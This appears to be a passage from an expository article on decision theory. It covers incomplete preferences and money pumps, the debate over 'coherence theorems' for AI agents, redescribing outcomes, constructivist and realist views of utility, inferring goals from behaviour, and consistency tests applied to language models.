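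Critics also appeal to the long run. Over many independent gambles, an agent's average result will very probably be close to the expected one, so if she is cautious about each gamble separately, she will probably have less in total. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who receives £100,000 a year for ten years. Each year she can put it in the bank at no interest or invest it in a new startup that has a 20% chance of repaying ten times the investment. If she always chooses the startups and never reinvests her winnings, she needs only one success to match the bank's £1,000,000, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if she stakes everything she owns each year, one failure ruins her, and the chance of surviving all ten years is about one in ten million. Averages are a good guide when the gambles are numerous and independent and the agent can survive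 losing them. Many important decisions meet none of these conditions, and an agent like Buchak's can also apply her formula to the whole series at once.

### Preferences with gaps

Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and that he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Completeness may seem impossible to violate, because anyone offered two things must end up with one of them or neither, and someone who picks at random is presumably indifferent.

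Thornley uses a simple test to show that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollars. If a dollar is added to one pot, she will prefer it, which shows that she was indifferent. Now suppose she also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her undecided, but if she had been indifferent, it would have made her prefer the egg. Thornley calls her attitude a *preferential gap*.

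A set of utility functions can describe a gap, which a single function can't. Suppose the agent has two functions. One gives the egg 10 and the album 6, the other gives the egg 6 and the album 10, and both give a dollar 0.01. She prefers one lottery to another only if both functions give it a higher expected utility. Adding a dollar to the egg raises its utilities to 10.01 and 6.01, which are still above the album's on the first function and below it on the second, so she still prefers neither. Adding a dollar to one of the pots raises its utility on both functions, so she prefers that pot.

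Economists have proved a version of the VNM theorem that does not require completeness. If an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable continuity condition, then some set of utility functions represents them. One example is a committee that prefers an option only when every member does, with one utility function for each member. Another is a person who cares about several things and has no settled way of trading them off against each other.

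### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that mathematical results they call *coherence theorems* rule out agents of this kind. They say that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans, so a sufficiently capable artificial agent will be a maximiser. Thornley, who traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists.

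He goes through the usual candidates. Neither the VNM theorem nor Savage's theorem is about dominated plans. *Dutch book* arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability or who revise them in the wrong way, but these arguments place no constraints on preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It says that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

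Many of the replies to Thornley's post were about the phrase "coherence theorem". Several readers found his definition too narrow. They used the term for any result showing that agents who avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have some kind of consistency, and the theorems on his list plainly qualify by that standard. Levine uses the phrase even more loosely, for the VNM theorem itself. Thornley answered that people may use the words as they like, but that the argument about artificial agents needs a theorem of the kind he had defined. He is right, because none of the theorems that a broader definition brings in shows that an agent who avoids dominated plans must have complete preferences.

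Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a more substantial objection. Nobody can exploit a rock, because it has no preferences, but he thought this did not refute the theorems. He wanted an example of a capable agent that acts incoherently and still avoids dominated plans. Thornley's example was an agent with a gap, much like the owner of the egg. The example's success depends on whether a money pump works against her.

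This agent might be vulnerable to a money pump. She has the egg, and a dealer offers her the album in exchange. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, and she may accept that too, leaving her a dollar worse off than if she had kept the egg. Unlike Maurice, however, she is never forced to do this, because she could refuse either offer without acting against any of her preferences.

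Thornley therefore proposes that someone who has turned down an option should never choose anything they consider worse than it. She has given up the egg, so she must not accept the egg minus a dollar, and she keeps the album.

He also argues that the rule will never require her to act against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can predict her own choices. Suppose she can either take X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. She wouldn't have waited if she considered both Y and Z worse than X, so at least one of them is no worse than X. If the rule excludes Y because it is worse than X, then Z must be no worse than X, and she has to take it. She can't prefer Y to Z, because then Z would, by transitivity, be worse than X.

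Gustafsson's argument would block this escape. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. When she has the album and the dealer offers the egg less a dollar, it shouldn't matter that she once had the egg, so accepting can't be irrational. But the two swaps together are irrational, because they leave her with less than she started with. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so her mistake must have been giving up the egg. From this he derives a general duty to avoid such situations, and then builds a pump that an agent who respects that duty can't escape.

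Buchak's agent rejected his first assumption. It is attractive as a safeguard against brooding over past losses, but it is hard to see why someone with a gap in her preferences should accept it. She has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so she needs some other way to choose, and remembering what she has given up does her no harm. The assumption is weaker still if we are trying to predict how capable agents will behave rather than say what rationality demands of them, because we would need to know that such agents never keep track of the options they have declined.

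Thornley's rule needs repairs. Suppose someone turns down £50 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and a collector then offers her £40 for it. As first stated, the rule requires her to refuse, because £40 is worse than the £50 she turned down. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley limited the rule to situations where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

Another weakness is that the rule applies only to options the agent has already turned down. Suppose the dealer offers to swap her egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps the egg when she could have had the egg and a dollar. Thornley uses this case against a rival rule, trading only for something one strictly prefers. But his own rule, taken literally, also permits the refusal, because she has not yet turned anything down. To be sure of avoiding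 such losses, she has to compare the available plans at the outset, discard any that is worse than another, and stick to the one she chooses.

Planning ahead brings an agent with incomplete preferences closer to a utility maximiser. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that such an agent can gain by completing her preferences. Suppose she has two utility functions, and tomorrow a fair coin will determine which of two swaps she is offered. The first would raise her utility by 3 on one function and lower it by 1 on the other, and the second would do the reverse. If she accepts only swaps that both functions favour, she will refuse whichever one she is offered. But if she commits today to accepting either, her expected gain is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 on both functions. Both functions therefore favour committing, but to carry out the plan she must act tomorrow as if she preferred a swap about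 which she has no preference.

More generally, suppose an agent has finitely many plans and utility functions, and can also toss coins to choose among the plans. If no alternative, including those that use coin tosses, is at least as good as her plan on every function and better on some, then her plan maximises a weighted average of the functions. An onlooker who saw her carry it out could therefore describe her as an expected utility maximiser.

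This is a serious reply to Thornley, but it doesn't restore the axiom. The agent needs to know roughly which offers are coming and be able to commit herself. Many weightings may give her an undominated plan, and her preferences don't determine which she should use, so she could use one this year and another the next. As Thornley told his critics, it matters whether agents must complete their preferences in advance or only settle particular gaps when circumstances require it. Some readers said an outside observer couldn't see the difference, since an agent that remembers its past choices will look more and more like one with complete preferences. Thornley accepted that this could happen after enough varied choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

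### Redescribing the outcomes

Many philosophers accept the Allais choices as reasonable and still defend the axioms. They say the table leaves out part of what the agent cares about. Someone who chooses D and draws the blue ball gets nothing when she could have had £1,000 for certain, which is more painful than getting nothing after choosing B.

Suppose again that each pound adds 1 to her utility. D then has an expected utility of 1,028, against 1,000 for C. If disappointment is to explain her choice, it must lower the utility of the blue outcome in D by more than 2,800, since that outcome has only a 1% chance, and this is a lot of disappointment over £1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also notes that she might make the same choices if the draw took place after her death and the money went to her children, who would never hear about the lottery. It therefore suggests a different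 description, on which she dislikes having taken a risk she could have avoided. This is true of every outcome of D. If this dislike lowers the utility of each of them by 30, then D is worth 998 and she is right to choose C. It doesn't affect A or B, since neither had a safe alternative, so B is still worth more than A, at 228 against 200.

Some preferences seem to require us to include how an outcome came about in its description. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of tossing the coin lies halfway between the other two, so it can't be the highest. But wanting to be fair isn't irrational. Once we count "Ben gets it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from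 "Ben gets it because his mother chose him", she can satisfy all the axioms.

The same approach works for Maurice, who thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could have gone to the mountains, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If staying home is a different outcome in each case, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) turns this move into a theorem. It considers agents who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. For example, a doctor might think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let a patient die whom the drug would have saved. Her utilities depend on the *potential outcomes*, the result each available treatment would have, and not just on the *realised outcome*, the result of the treatment she gives.

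Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that utilities that depend on what would have happened under another choice break the VNM axioms and lead to absurd advice. In their example, someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7, independently of each other. A utility function awards 1 point for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed, half a point for surviving with the second when the first would have killed, and nothing otherwise. The first gun's expected score is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the second's is ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the first gun even though it is more likely to kill.

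Koch and colleagues reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. They imagine a judge who can release a defendant before trial or demand cash bail. 5/6 of defendants avoid a new arrest if released, and 6/7 do if given bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a new arrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release.

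Their main result is that these preferences satisfy all four axioms if we define an outcome to include the decision and all the potential outcomes. They then apply the ordinary VNM theorem to lotteries over these richer outcomes. The preferences violate the axioms only if we look at realised outcomes alone.

One of their examples has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. Lottery *a* pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery *b* pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery *c* pays 3, 5 or 7. The agent gets a utility of 1 if her lottery pays more than the one she rejected, and otherwise 0. If the draws are independent, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each with probability 5/9. Her preferences form a cycle over the three lotteries but not over the richer outcomes, because choosing *a* and rejecting *b* is a different outcome from choosing *a* and rejecting *c*. In each pair, choosing the lottery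 more likely to win has an expected utility of 5/9 and choosing the other has 4/9, which gives a consistent ranking.

The Allais choices can be explained in a similar way. Koch and colleagues use a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence over amounts of money excludes this pattern. A utility function that penalises regret more than it rewards relief can produce the pattern. Over the richer outcomes, the pattern is consistent with independence, because independence applies only when we mix two lotteries with the *same* third lottery. Once each outcome records what the agent chose, the two mixtures no longer share a third lottery.

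Under this rescue, the agent with the three lotteries formally satisfies transitivity, but a dealer could still offer her *b* for *c*, then *a* for *b*, then *c* for *a*, at a small charge each time. If she judged each swap separately, she would pay to end up where she started, just as Maurice did. Koch and colleagues show that she can avoid cycles by evaluating all three lotteries together. But her choice between two lotteries may then depend on a third that she can't choose, and her preferences over realised outcomes can still violate independence.

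Richer outcomes also undermine the method of measuring utility. To find the mother's utilities, we would have to ask her about a lottery between "Abbie gets it without any chance process" and "Ben gets it without any chance process". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that no such lottery is possible, since a lottery is a chance process. Completeness still requires her to have preferences about it. Koch and colleagues face a related difficulty, because their agent must rank policies that depend on what would have happened under every treatment. No doctor could carry out such policies, since nobody observes more than one of the results. The agent must also compare policies across different populations. Her choices within a single population fit many different utility functions equally well, even if we know that population's probabilities.

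The main drawback of letting outcomes include anything at all is that any behaviour then maximises some utility function, so the axioms by themselves exclude neither the Allais choices nor Maurice's. To get standard expected utility back, Koch and colleagues have to add a fifth axiom, which requires the agent to be indifferent to what would have happened under the decisions she didn't make. Independence seems compelling largely because of an assumption like this one, which economists make without stating it when they list only sums of money as outcomes. Whether a rational agent must accept it depends on what she may care about, and Koch and colleagues leave that question to the people who have to make the decisions.

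## The view that preferences leave the decision procedure open

A traveller whose preferences satisfy the VNM axioms need not choose by consulting a utility function. *Constructivism* is the view that utilities only summarise a pattern of preferences. A constructivist treats preferences as more basic than utilities and accepts any process that produces those preferences.

### Choosing as if

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave a famous statement of this idea in 1948, proposing that people facing risk choose *as if* they knew the odds and compared expected utilities. They didn't claim that anyone consciously makes these calculations, and they thought the hypothesis should be judged by its predictions. They compared such people to an expert billiards player. We can predict his shots well by supposing that he uses complicated formulas to calculate the angles, even if he knows no mathematics.

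People's choices are the evidence for a hypothesis of this kind. The economist Chris Starmer, who has written on Friedman's methodology, revisits how the 1948 article and a 1952 sequel discuss the empirical support for expected utility. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, uses the 1948 article to show how the theory of choice separated economics from psychology.

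In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against saying that a person prefers one option to another because it has the higher utility. If someone prefers Rome to Oslo, we give Rome the higher number because of that preference. Citing the number as the reason for her preference would be like explaining a runner's victory by her place at the top of the results.

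Buchak's *Decision Theory* separates two questions about utility. One is whether preferences define an agent's utilities or only help us discover them. The other is whether those utilities correspond to anything in her mind, such as the strength of her desires. Someone can think that preferences partly define utility and that utility is still psychologically real. Friedman and Savage's "as if" account doesn't require utility to be psychologically real.

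Whether utility is only a summary of preferences affects what it means to tell someone to maximise expected utility. On a narrow reading, the advice is to maximise the expectation of the utility function you already have. On a wide reading, it is to choose in a way that maximises the expectation of some utility function or other. If utility is only a summary, the advice can only be read widely, as advice to satisfy the axioms. The narrow reading is unavailable because someone who violates the axioms has no utility function to consult, while someone who satisfies them is already maximising the expectation of one.

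### Four ways to make the same choices

Ada, Boris, Clara and Dan all like Rome best and home least, and all find Oslo exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home. If a dealer offers them only lotteries over these three outcomes in which every probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 66 possible lotteries, which make 2,145 pairs.

- Ada gives Rome a utility of 1, Oslo 0.7 and home 0. She multiplies each utility by its probability, adds the results and takes the lottery with the higher total.
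- Boris does the same with 10u + 5, so his utilities are 15, 12 and 5.
- Clara turns each lottery into an equivalent chance of Rome. She fills a bag with 100 slips of paper in the right proportions, swaps every ten Oslo slips for seven Rome slips and three home slips, and counts the Rome slips.
- Dan has a book that lists the better lottery in every pair, or records a tie.

The dealer offers them Oslo for certain or a ticket with a 50% chance of Rome, a 30% chance of Oslo and a 20% chance of home. Ada compares 0.7 with 0.71, Boris compares 12 with 12.1, and Clara compares 70 slips with 71. Dan turns to the page for this pair. All four take the ticket, and they will agree about each of the other 2,144 pairs.

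| Traveller | Storage | Work for each choice | A lottery outside the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Three utilities | Two multiplications and two additions, then a comparison | The same method works |
| Boris | Three utilities | Six multiplications and four additions, then a comparison | The same method works |
| Clara | One exchange rate | Swapping and counting slips | The same method works, perhaps with more slips |
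| Dan | 2,145 verdicts | One look-up | The book has no answer |

Ada has less arithmetic to do than Boris because she can skip multiplying by 1 and 0. The choice of zero and unit doesn't affect anyone's preferences, but it can shorten a calculation. Such differences can even change which act is best if thinking takes time or effort, but for these four it takes neither.

Dan is quick because all the work went into making the book. If the dealer adds a fourth destination, the book must cover 40,755 pairs of 286 lotteries, while Ada needs only one more number. Dan could save space by listing the lotteries in order of preference and marking the ties, which would take 66 entries for the original menu. This works only because his preferences are complete and transitive.

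Now the dealer offers a new ticket with a 45% chance of Rome, a 35% chance of Oslo and a 20% chance of home. Ada values it at 0.695 and prefers a guaranteed trip to Oslo. Boris gets 11.95 for the ticket, which is less than 12 for Oslo. Clara doubles the number of slips to avoid having half a slip, and counts 139 for the ticket against 140 for Oslo. Dan has no entry for the ticket. His book ranks it above Oslo if he rounds the chances to 50%, 30% and 20%, but below Oslo if he rounds them to 40%, 40% and 20%.

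Whether Clara and Ada use one procedure or two depends on how finely we describe procedures. Clara's count, divided by the number of slips, always equals Ada's total, so a sceptic might say that Clara is doing Ada's sum with slips of paper. But Clara never needs the idea that Oslo has a certain worth. She treats 0.7 as a rate at which she will exchange one kind of slip for others, and her method follows the proof of the theorem more closely than Ada's does. Dan's method differs from both on any sensible description.

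Dan's case also shows a limit to the constructivist claim. VNM preferences cover infinitely many lotteries, so no finite book could contain every verdict. An agent with finite storage and complete VNM preferences must therefore have some general method for producing answers. Its preferences rule out a book like Dan's, though they don't determine whether the method is more like Ada's or Clara's.

### Formulas that fit every preference

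The four travellers use different procedures, but the same standard formula summarises their preferences. Constructivists can go further, because that formula is only one way of summarising preferences. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern (2003) study what happens when the formula's ingredients vary.

Chu and Halpern replace each part of the ordinary expected utility formula with something more general. Beliefs may take values such as "likely" and "very likely", and tastes may take values such as "bad" and "better". One operation replaces multiplication and another replaces addition, and any relation under which each value is at least as good as itself can replace "less than or equal to". They call the result *generalised expected utility*.

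Suppose Ada has two forecasts of the chance of an airline strike, 20% and 60%, and can't tell which is right. She can book a flight to Rome, which a strike would cancel, leaving her at home, or take a train that is certain to reach Oslo. Her utilities are 1 for Rome, 0.7 for Oslo and 0 for staying home. The flight's generalised expected utility is the pair (0.8, 0.4), with one number for each forecast, and the train's is (0.7, 0.7). If one option beats another only when it is better on both forecasts, she can't compare the two trips. If she compares options by their lower number, she prefers the train. Her preferences therefore depend on how she compares the pairs, even though her tastes and beliefs stay the same.

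With this much freedom, Chu and Halpern prove that *every* preference relation on acts has a generalised expected-utility representation. An act here is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The proof works by making each act its own expected utility:

- The utility of an outcome is the outcome itself, so the utility of Rome is "Rome".
- The plausibility of an event is the event itself, so the plausibility of no strike is "no strike".
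- "Multiplying" an event by an outcome pairs them, which gives "Rome if there is no strike".
- "Adding" puts the pairs together, which gives "Rome if there is no strike, home if there is".

The total completely describes the act of booking the flight. Chu and Halpern then rank these totals the same way the agent ranks the acts, so if her preferences form a cycle, the ranking of the totals does too. Even Maurice, whose preferences are cyclic, therefore counts as a maximiser of generalised expected utility.

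The one requirement is that the agent treat acts alike if they have the same outcome in every state. For example, Alice has a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry. If she prefers carrying the red one, no representation can capture this, since both umbrellas keep her equally dry. Treating acts as functions from states to outcomes meets this requirement automatically, because carrying the red umbrella and carrying the blue one are then the same act.

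We learn nothing about an agent's preferences from the bare fact that some formula represents them, because the formula can vary as much as the preferences can. Chu and Halpern regard this as an advantage, because they want a common framework for studying decision rules. They recover more demanding theories by adding constraints, and show which constraint corresponds to each of the first six conditions in Savage's theorem. For example, an agent's preferences are transitive exactly when the ranking of the acts' expected utilities is transitive.

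Standard expected utility, by contrast, fixes the numbers, the operations and the order in advance. We can count what this rules out in Dan's book. If an expected utility maximiser prefers Rome to Oslo and Oslo to home, his verdicts on Dan's menu depend only on where Oslo's utility falls between 0 (home) and 1 (Rome). The verdicts change only at fractions with a denominator of at most ten, such as 1/2 or 5/7. There are 31 such fractions and 32 gaps around them, so only 63 versions of the book are consistent with expected utility, whereas the number of ways to fill in its 2,145 entries with "first", "second" or "tie" has more than a thousand digits. The standard formula therefore severely restricts what the book may contain, but it doesn't imply that the book's owner calculates anything.

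Chu and Halpern also distinguish representing a preference relation from representing a decision rule. A decision rule turns any tastes and beliefs into preferences, and one rule represents another only if they agree across all these inputs. Ada and Dan agree now, but suppose they both come to like Oslo less and value it at 0.5. Ada changes one number, while Dan has to correct 191 of the 2,145 entries in his book, which contains no instructions for doing so. A record of someone's preferences at one time doesn't show how they would respond to a change of taste.

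### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

So far we have taken the preferences as given and asked what procedure might produce them. The reverse problem is to start with behaviour and work out what the agent wants. This is harder than the uniqueness clause of the VNM theorem suggests, because the agent may be bad at getting what she wants.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation. A *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

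They prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. A traveller who always goes to Rome might be:

- a successful maximiser who likes Rome best;
- a perfect failure who likes Rome least and always does the worst thing by her own lights;
- someone who goes to Rome automatically and doesn't care where she ends up.

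Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy. They contrast this problem with two familiar ones. Rescaling a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is as harmless as converting Ada's utilities into Boris's. An optimal agent's behaviour in one environment may also fit several goals, but an observer can solve this by watching her in enough different environments. If she may be irrational in unknown ways, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching her in more environments doesn't remove it.

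We can't determine whether the traveller loves Rome or hates it by preferring the simplest explanation, however ridiculous the perfect failure seems as a hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The automatic traveller is hardly more complicated than her behaviour, since her planner just repeats it. The perfect failure is hardly more complicated than the successful maximiser, since reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra instructions.

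The result depends on the programming language. We could design one in which the correct pair has a very short description and all the others have long ones, but we would need to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations such as reversing a goal in a few steps. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that an account of someone's goals and biases that we would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples concerns the Allais choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. An observer who wants to separate the chooser's goals from her mistakes has to decide which answer is rational.

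This seems to threaten the idea that preferences have a definite content. A constructivist who identifies preference with choice can reply that if preferring Rome just is being disposed to choose it, no traveller can always choose what she likes least. But the VNM theorem gives utilities that are unique up to scale only after we have decided what the preferences are, and reading them directly from choices amounts to assuming that the planner maximises.

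This ambiguity matters when someone wants to help her. A free flight to Rome will please her if she is the successful maximiser and distress her if she is the perfect failure, although her past behaviour is the same in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who knows nothing about her planner risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whatever policy the helper follows. To do better, the helper needs assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call *normative assumptions*. They conclude that people must already share some of these, since people often agree about one another's preferences and errors.

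### The objection from complete histories

Constructivism faces a more direct threat if utility may depend on everything that happens. Any agent then maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to the complete history in which it does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises this argument and notes that it applies even to a creature that only twitches.

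Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point to argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, since the claim is an empty prediction if every possible behaviour is coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the same conclusion, and adds that coherence then can't imply that an agent pursues goals in any sense that excludes some behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also broadly agrees with Shah, but treats the issue as more complex than he suggests. Its author later lost confidence in its definitions.

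The argument resembles Chu and Halpern's proof. They represent any preferences by letting the formula vary, while Shah keeps the standard formula and lets the outcomes vary. The axioms still restrict an agent's preferences among histories, but no behaviour could reveal a violation, because each choice becomes part of the history it produces.

The reply is to restrict which outcomes count as different. Suppose a traveller makes a strict choice from each pair of three destinations. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles, which transitivity rules out. With ten destinations there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only about 3.6 million come from a consistent ranking, so a random pattern would have roughly one chance in ten million of satisfying transitivity. But if "Rome instead of Oslo" and "Rome instead of home" count as different outcomes, no outcome appears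 in more than one choice, and every pattern satisfies transitivity.

Buchak sets out three rules for deciding when outcomes may count as different. John Broome would separate them only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would separate them only if the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Philip Pettit only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Maurice's preferences don't count as a cycle under Broome's rule if it is rational to care whether staying home means turning down Rome or the mountains, or under Dreier's and Pettit's rules if he does care.

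Each of these rules creates a problem for a constructivist. Broome's rule introduces a standard of reasonable concern that doesn't come from the agent's own preferences. The other two require information about Maurice that his choices can't supply, since nobody can offer him a choice between staying home instead of going to Rome and staying home instead of going to the mountains. A constructivist could count what Maurice says as evidence, or accept that the list of outcomes is an assumption made before the theorem applies. Either would keep the axioms from being trivial, but choices alone would no longer be enough to determine what someone prefers.

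There are also practical reasons to accept some restriction. Buchak points out that if any difference between situations can count as a difference in outcome, we can't distinguish a mistake from a different aim. Knowing what a person prefers in one situation then doesn't help us predict what they will prefer in a slightly different one. Friedman and Savage wanted to use their hypothesis to make predictions, so they needed outcomes that recur.

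### Testing answers without looking inside

Once the outcomes are fixed, an observer can test an agent for consistency without knowing how it works. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes doing this with large language models. He points out that a model's answers satisfy the conditions of a representation theorem if and only if some set of beliefs or preferences fits them, so nobody has to supply the correct answers in advance.

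The VNM axioms are awkward for this purpose because no finite test can cover every lottery, and the continuity axiom places no constraint on a finite collection of options. Andrews therefore uses theorems about beliefs and choices that apply to finite sets of answers.

One of these, due to Bruno de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. A bettor can sell it two bets that each pay 50p, one on rain for 30p and one on no rain for 25p. The bettor collects 55p and pays out 50p whether or not it rains, which guarantees a profit of 5% of the total stake. De Finetti proved that such a profit is possible exactly when no probability measure fits the model's answers, so Andrews uses the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence.

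Another, due to Sydney Afriat, concerns spending. Suppose a model has £1,000 to spend on nights away, with Rome at £100 a night and Oslo at £200. It books two nights in Rome and four in Oslo. The prices then swap, and it books four nights in Rome and two in Oslo. Each time, the other holiday would have cost only £800. If more nights are always better, no utility function fits both choices. Afriat's efficiency index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears, and here it is 0.8 out of a possible 1.

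Andrews's remaining test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money can together explain a model's investments. Andrews runs no new experiments and found no earlier study that had applied this test, or a closely related one, to language models.

There is more evidence about the simpler conditions. Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had average efficiency scores above 0.997 when dividing budgets in four kinds of task, higher than people in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the room for contradictions. Tak and colleagues tested models against the VNM axioms in 2026 and found widespread violations, though models that used more computation for reasoning did much better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly behave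 like expected utility maximisers. Ajayi and colleagues later found that considerable incoherence remained, so Andrews treats the earlier result as contested.

A model can fail these tests because the experimenter decides which options count as the same. Andrews would describe one problem in several ways and count conflicting answers as violations, even though a model might respond to the wording. If he treated the wording as part of the outcome, the answers would not conflict. He would also give the model a fixed role in each batch of questions, because a model playing a weather forecaster and then an investor need not be consistent across the two roles.

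A perfect score would not show that the model's objective is good, or even which objective it has. If Dan had valued Oslo at 0.72, any number between 5/7 and 3/4 would have given the same 2,145 verdicts, so someone who read his whole book could only narrow his value to that range. A perfect score also would not show how the model reaches its answers, since a table of memorised answers could score as well as a calculation.

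An observer needs other evidence to learn more. Yamin and colleagues, whose 2026 work Andrews reviews, asked language models for their probabilities as well as their choices. They tested, among other things, whether the stated probabilities fully explained the choices, and found violations of the conditions a rational decision-maker would meet.

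## The view that beliefs and utilities are real parts of the agent

*Realism* is the view that utilities and degrees of belief are psychological states that help to cause preferences. If we ask Ada why she chose the ticket over a guaranteed trip to Oslo, she may say that she loves Rome and had a good chance of getting there. A realist can accept this as a literal account of what led to her choice. For a constructivist, her utilities can't have caused her choice, because they only summarise her preferences. A realist will think that even a complete list of those preferences leaves out why she has them.

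Philosophers have mostly debated realism about subjective probabilities, which Savage's theorem derives from an agent's preferences, but much of the argument also applies to utilities.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that beliefs and desires affect more than preference, including emotion and memory. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. We naturally say that fear has interfered with the usual effect of their belief. That explanation makes sense only if the belief is more than a pattern in their choices. Similarly, a weak-willed dieter who eats the cake may be acting against what she most wants, which would be impossible if we read her utilities off her choices.

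Their most vivid case is about Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still attribute his old probabilities and utilities to him, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

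A constructivist will reply that this isn't possible, because someone who reliably protects Adler doesn't want to harm her. That may be true, but Meacham and Weisberg's point is that it doesn't follow from the theorem. It depends on a further claim about how minds work.

### One set of preferences, several sets of beliefs

Realists have their own problem, because they must explain what the agent's beliefs are like. Suppose a traveller faces Ada's choice between the flight to Rome and the train to Oslo, and thinks there is a 28% chance that a strike will cancel the flight. With Ada's utilities (1 for Rome, 0.7 for Oslo and 0 for home), the flight has an expected utility of 0.72 and the train 0.7, so she books the flight.

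An example in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda 2000) replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1. The traveller's number for "no strike" becomes 9 × 0.72 + 1 = 7.48, her number for "strike" becomes 3.52, and a certainty gets 10. These numbers are not probabilities on any scale, because either "strike" or "no strike" is certain to happen, yet their numbers add up to 11 rather than 10.

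The ordinary formula breaks down if we put these numbers into it. The flight gets 7.48. The train gets 10 × 0.7 = 7 if we treat Oslo as a single certain outcome, but 7.48 × 0.7 + 3.52 × 0.7 = 7.7 if we count Oslo with a strike and Oslo without one separately. To repair it, we subtract the utility each time before adding:

b·u − u = (9p + 1)·u − u = 9p·u.

Every act now has nine times its original expected utility. The flight gets 6.48 and the train 6.3 however we divide up the possibilities, so all preferences stay the same.

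The uniqueness clause of Savage's theorem does not by itself exclude b. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains that such clauses hold only relative to a decision rule. Only one probability function fits the preferences if the agent maximises expected utility, but a different one may fit if she combines her beliefs and tastes in another way.

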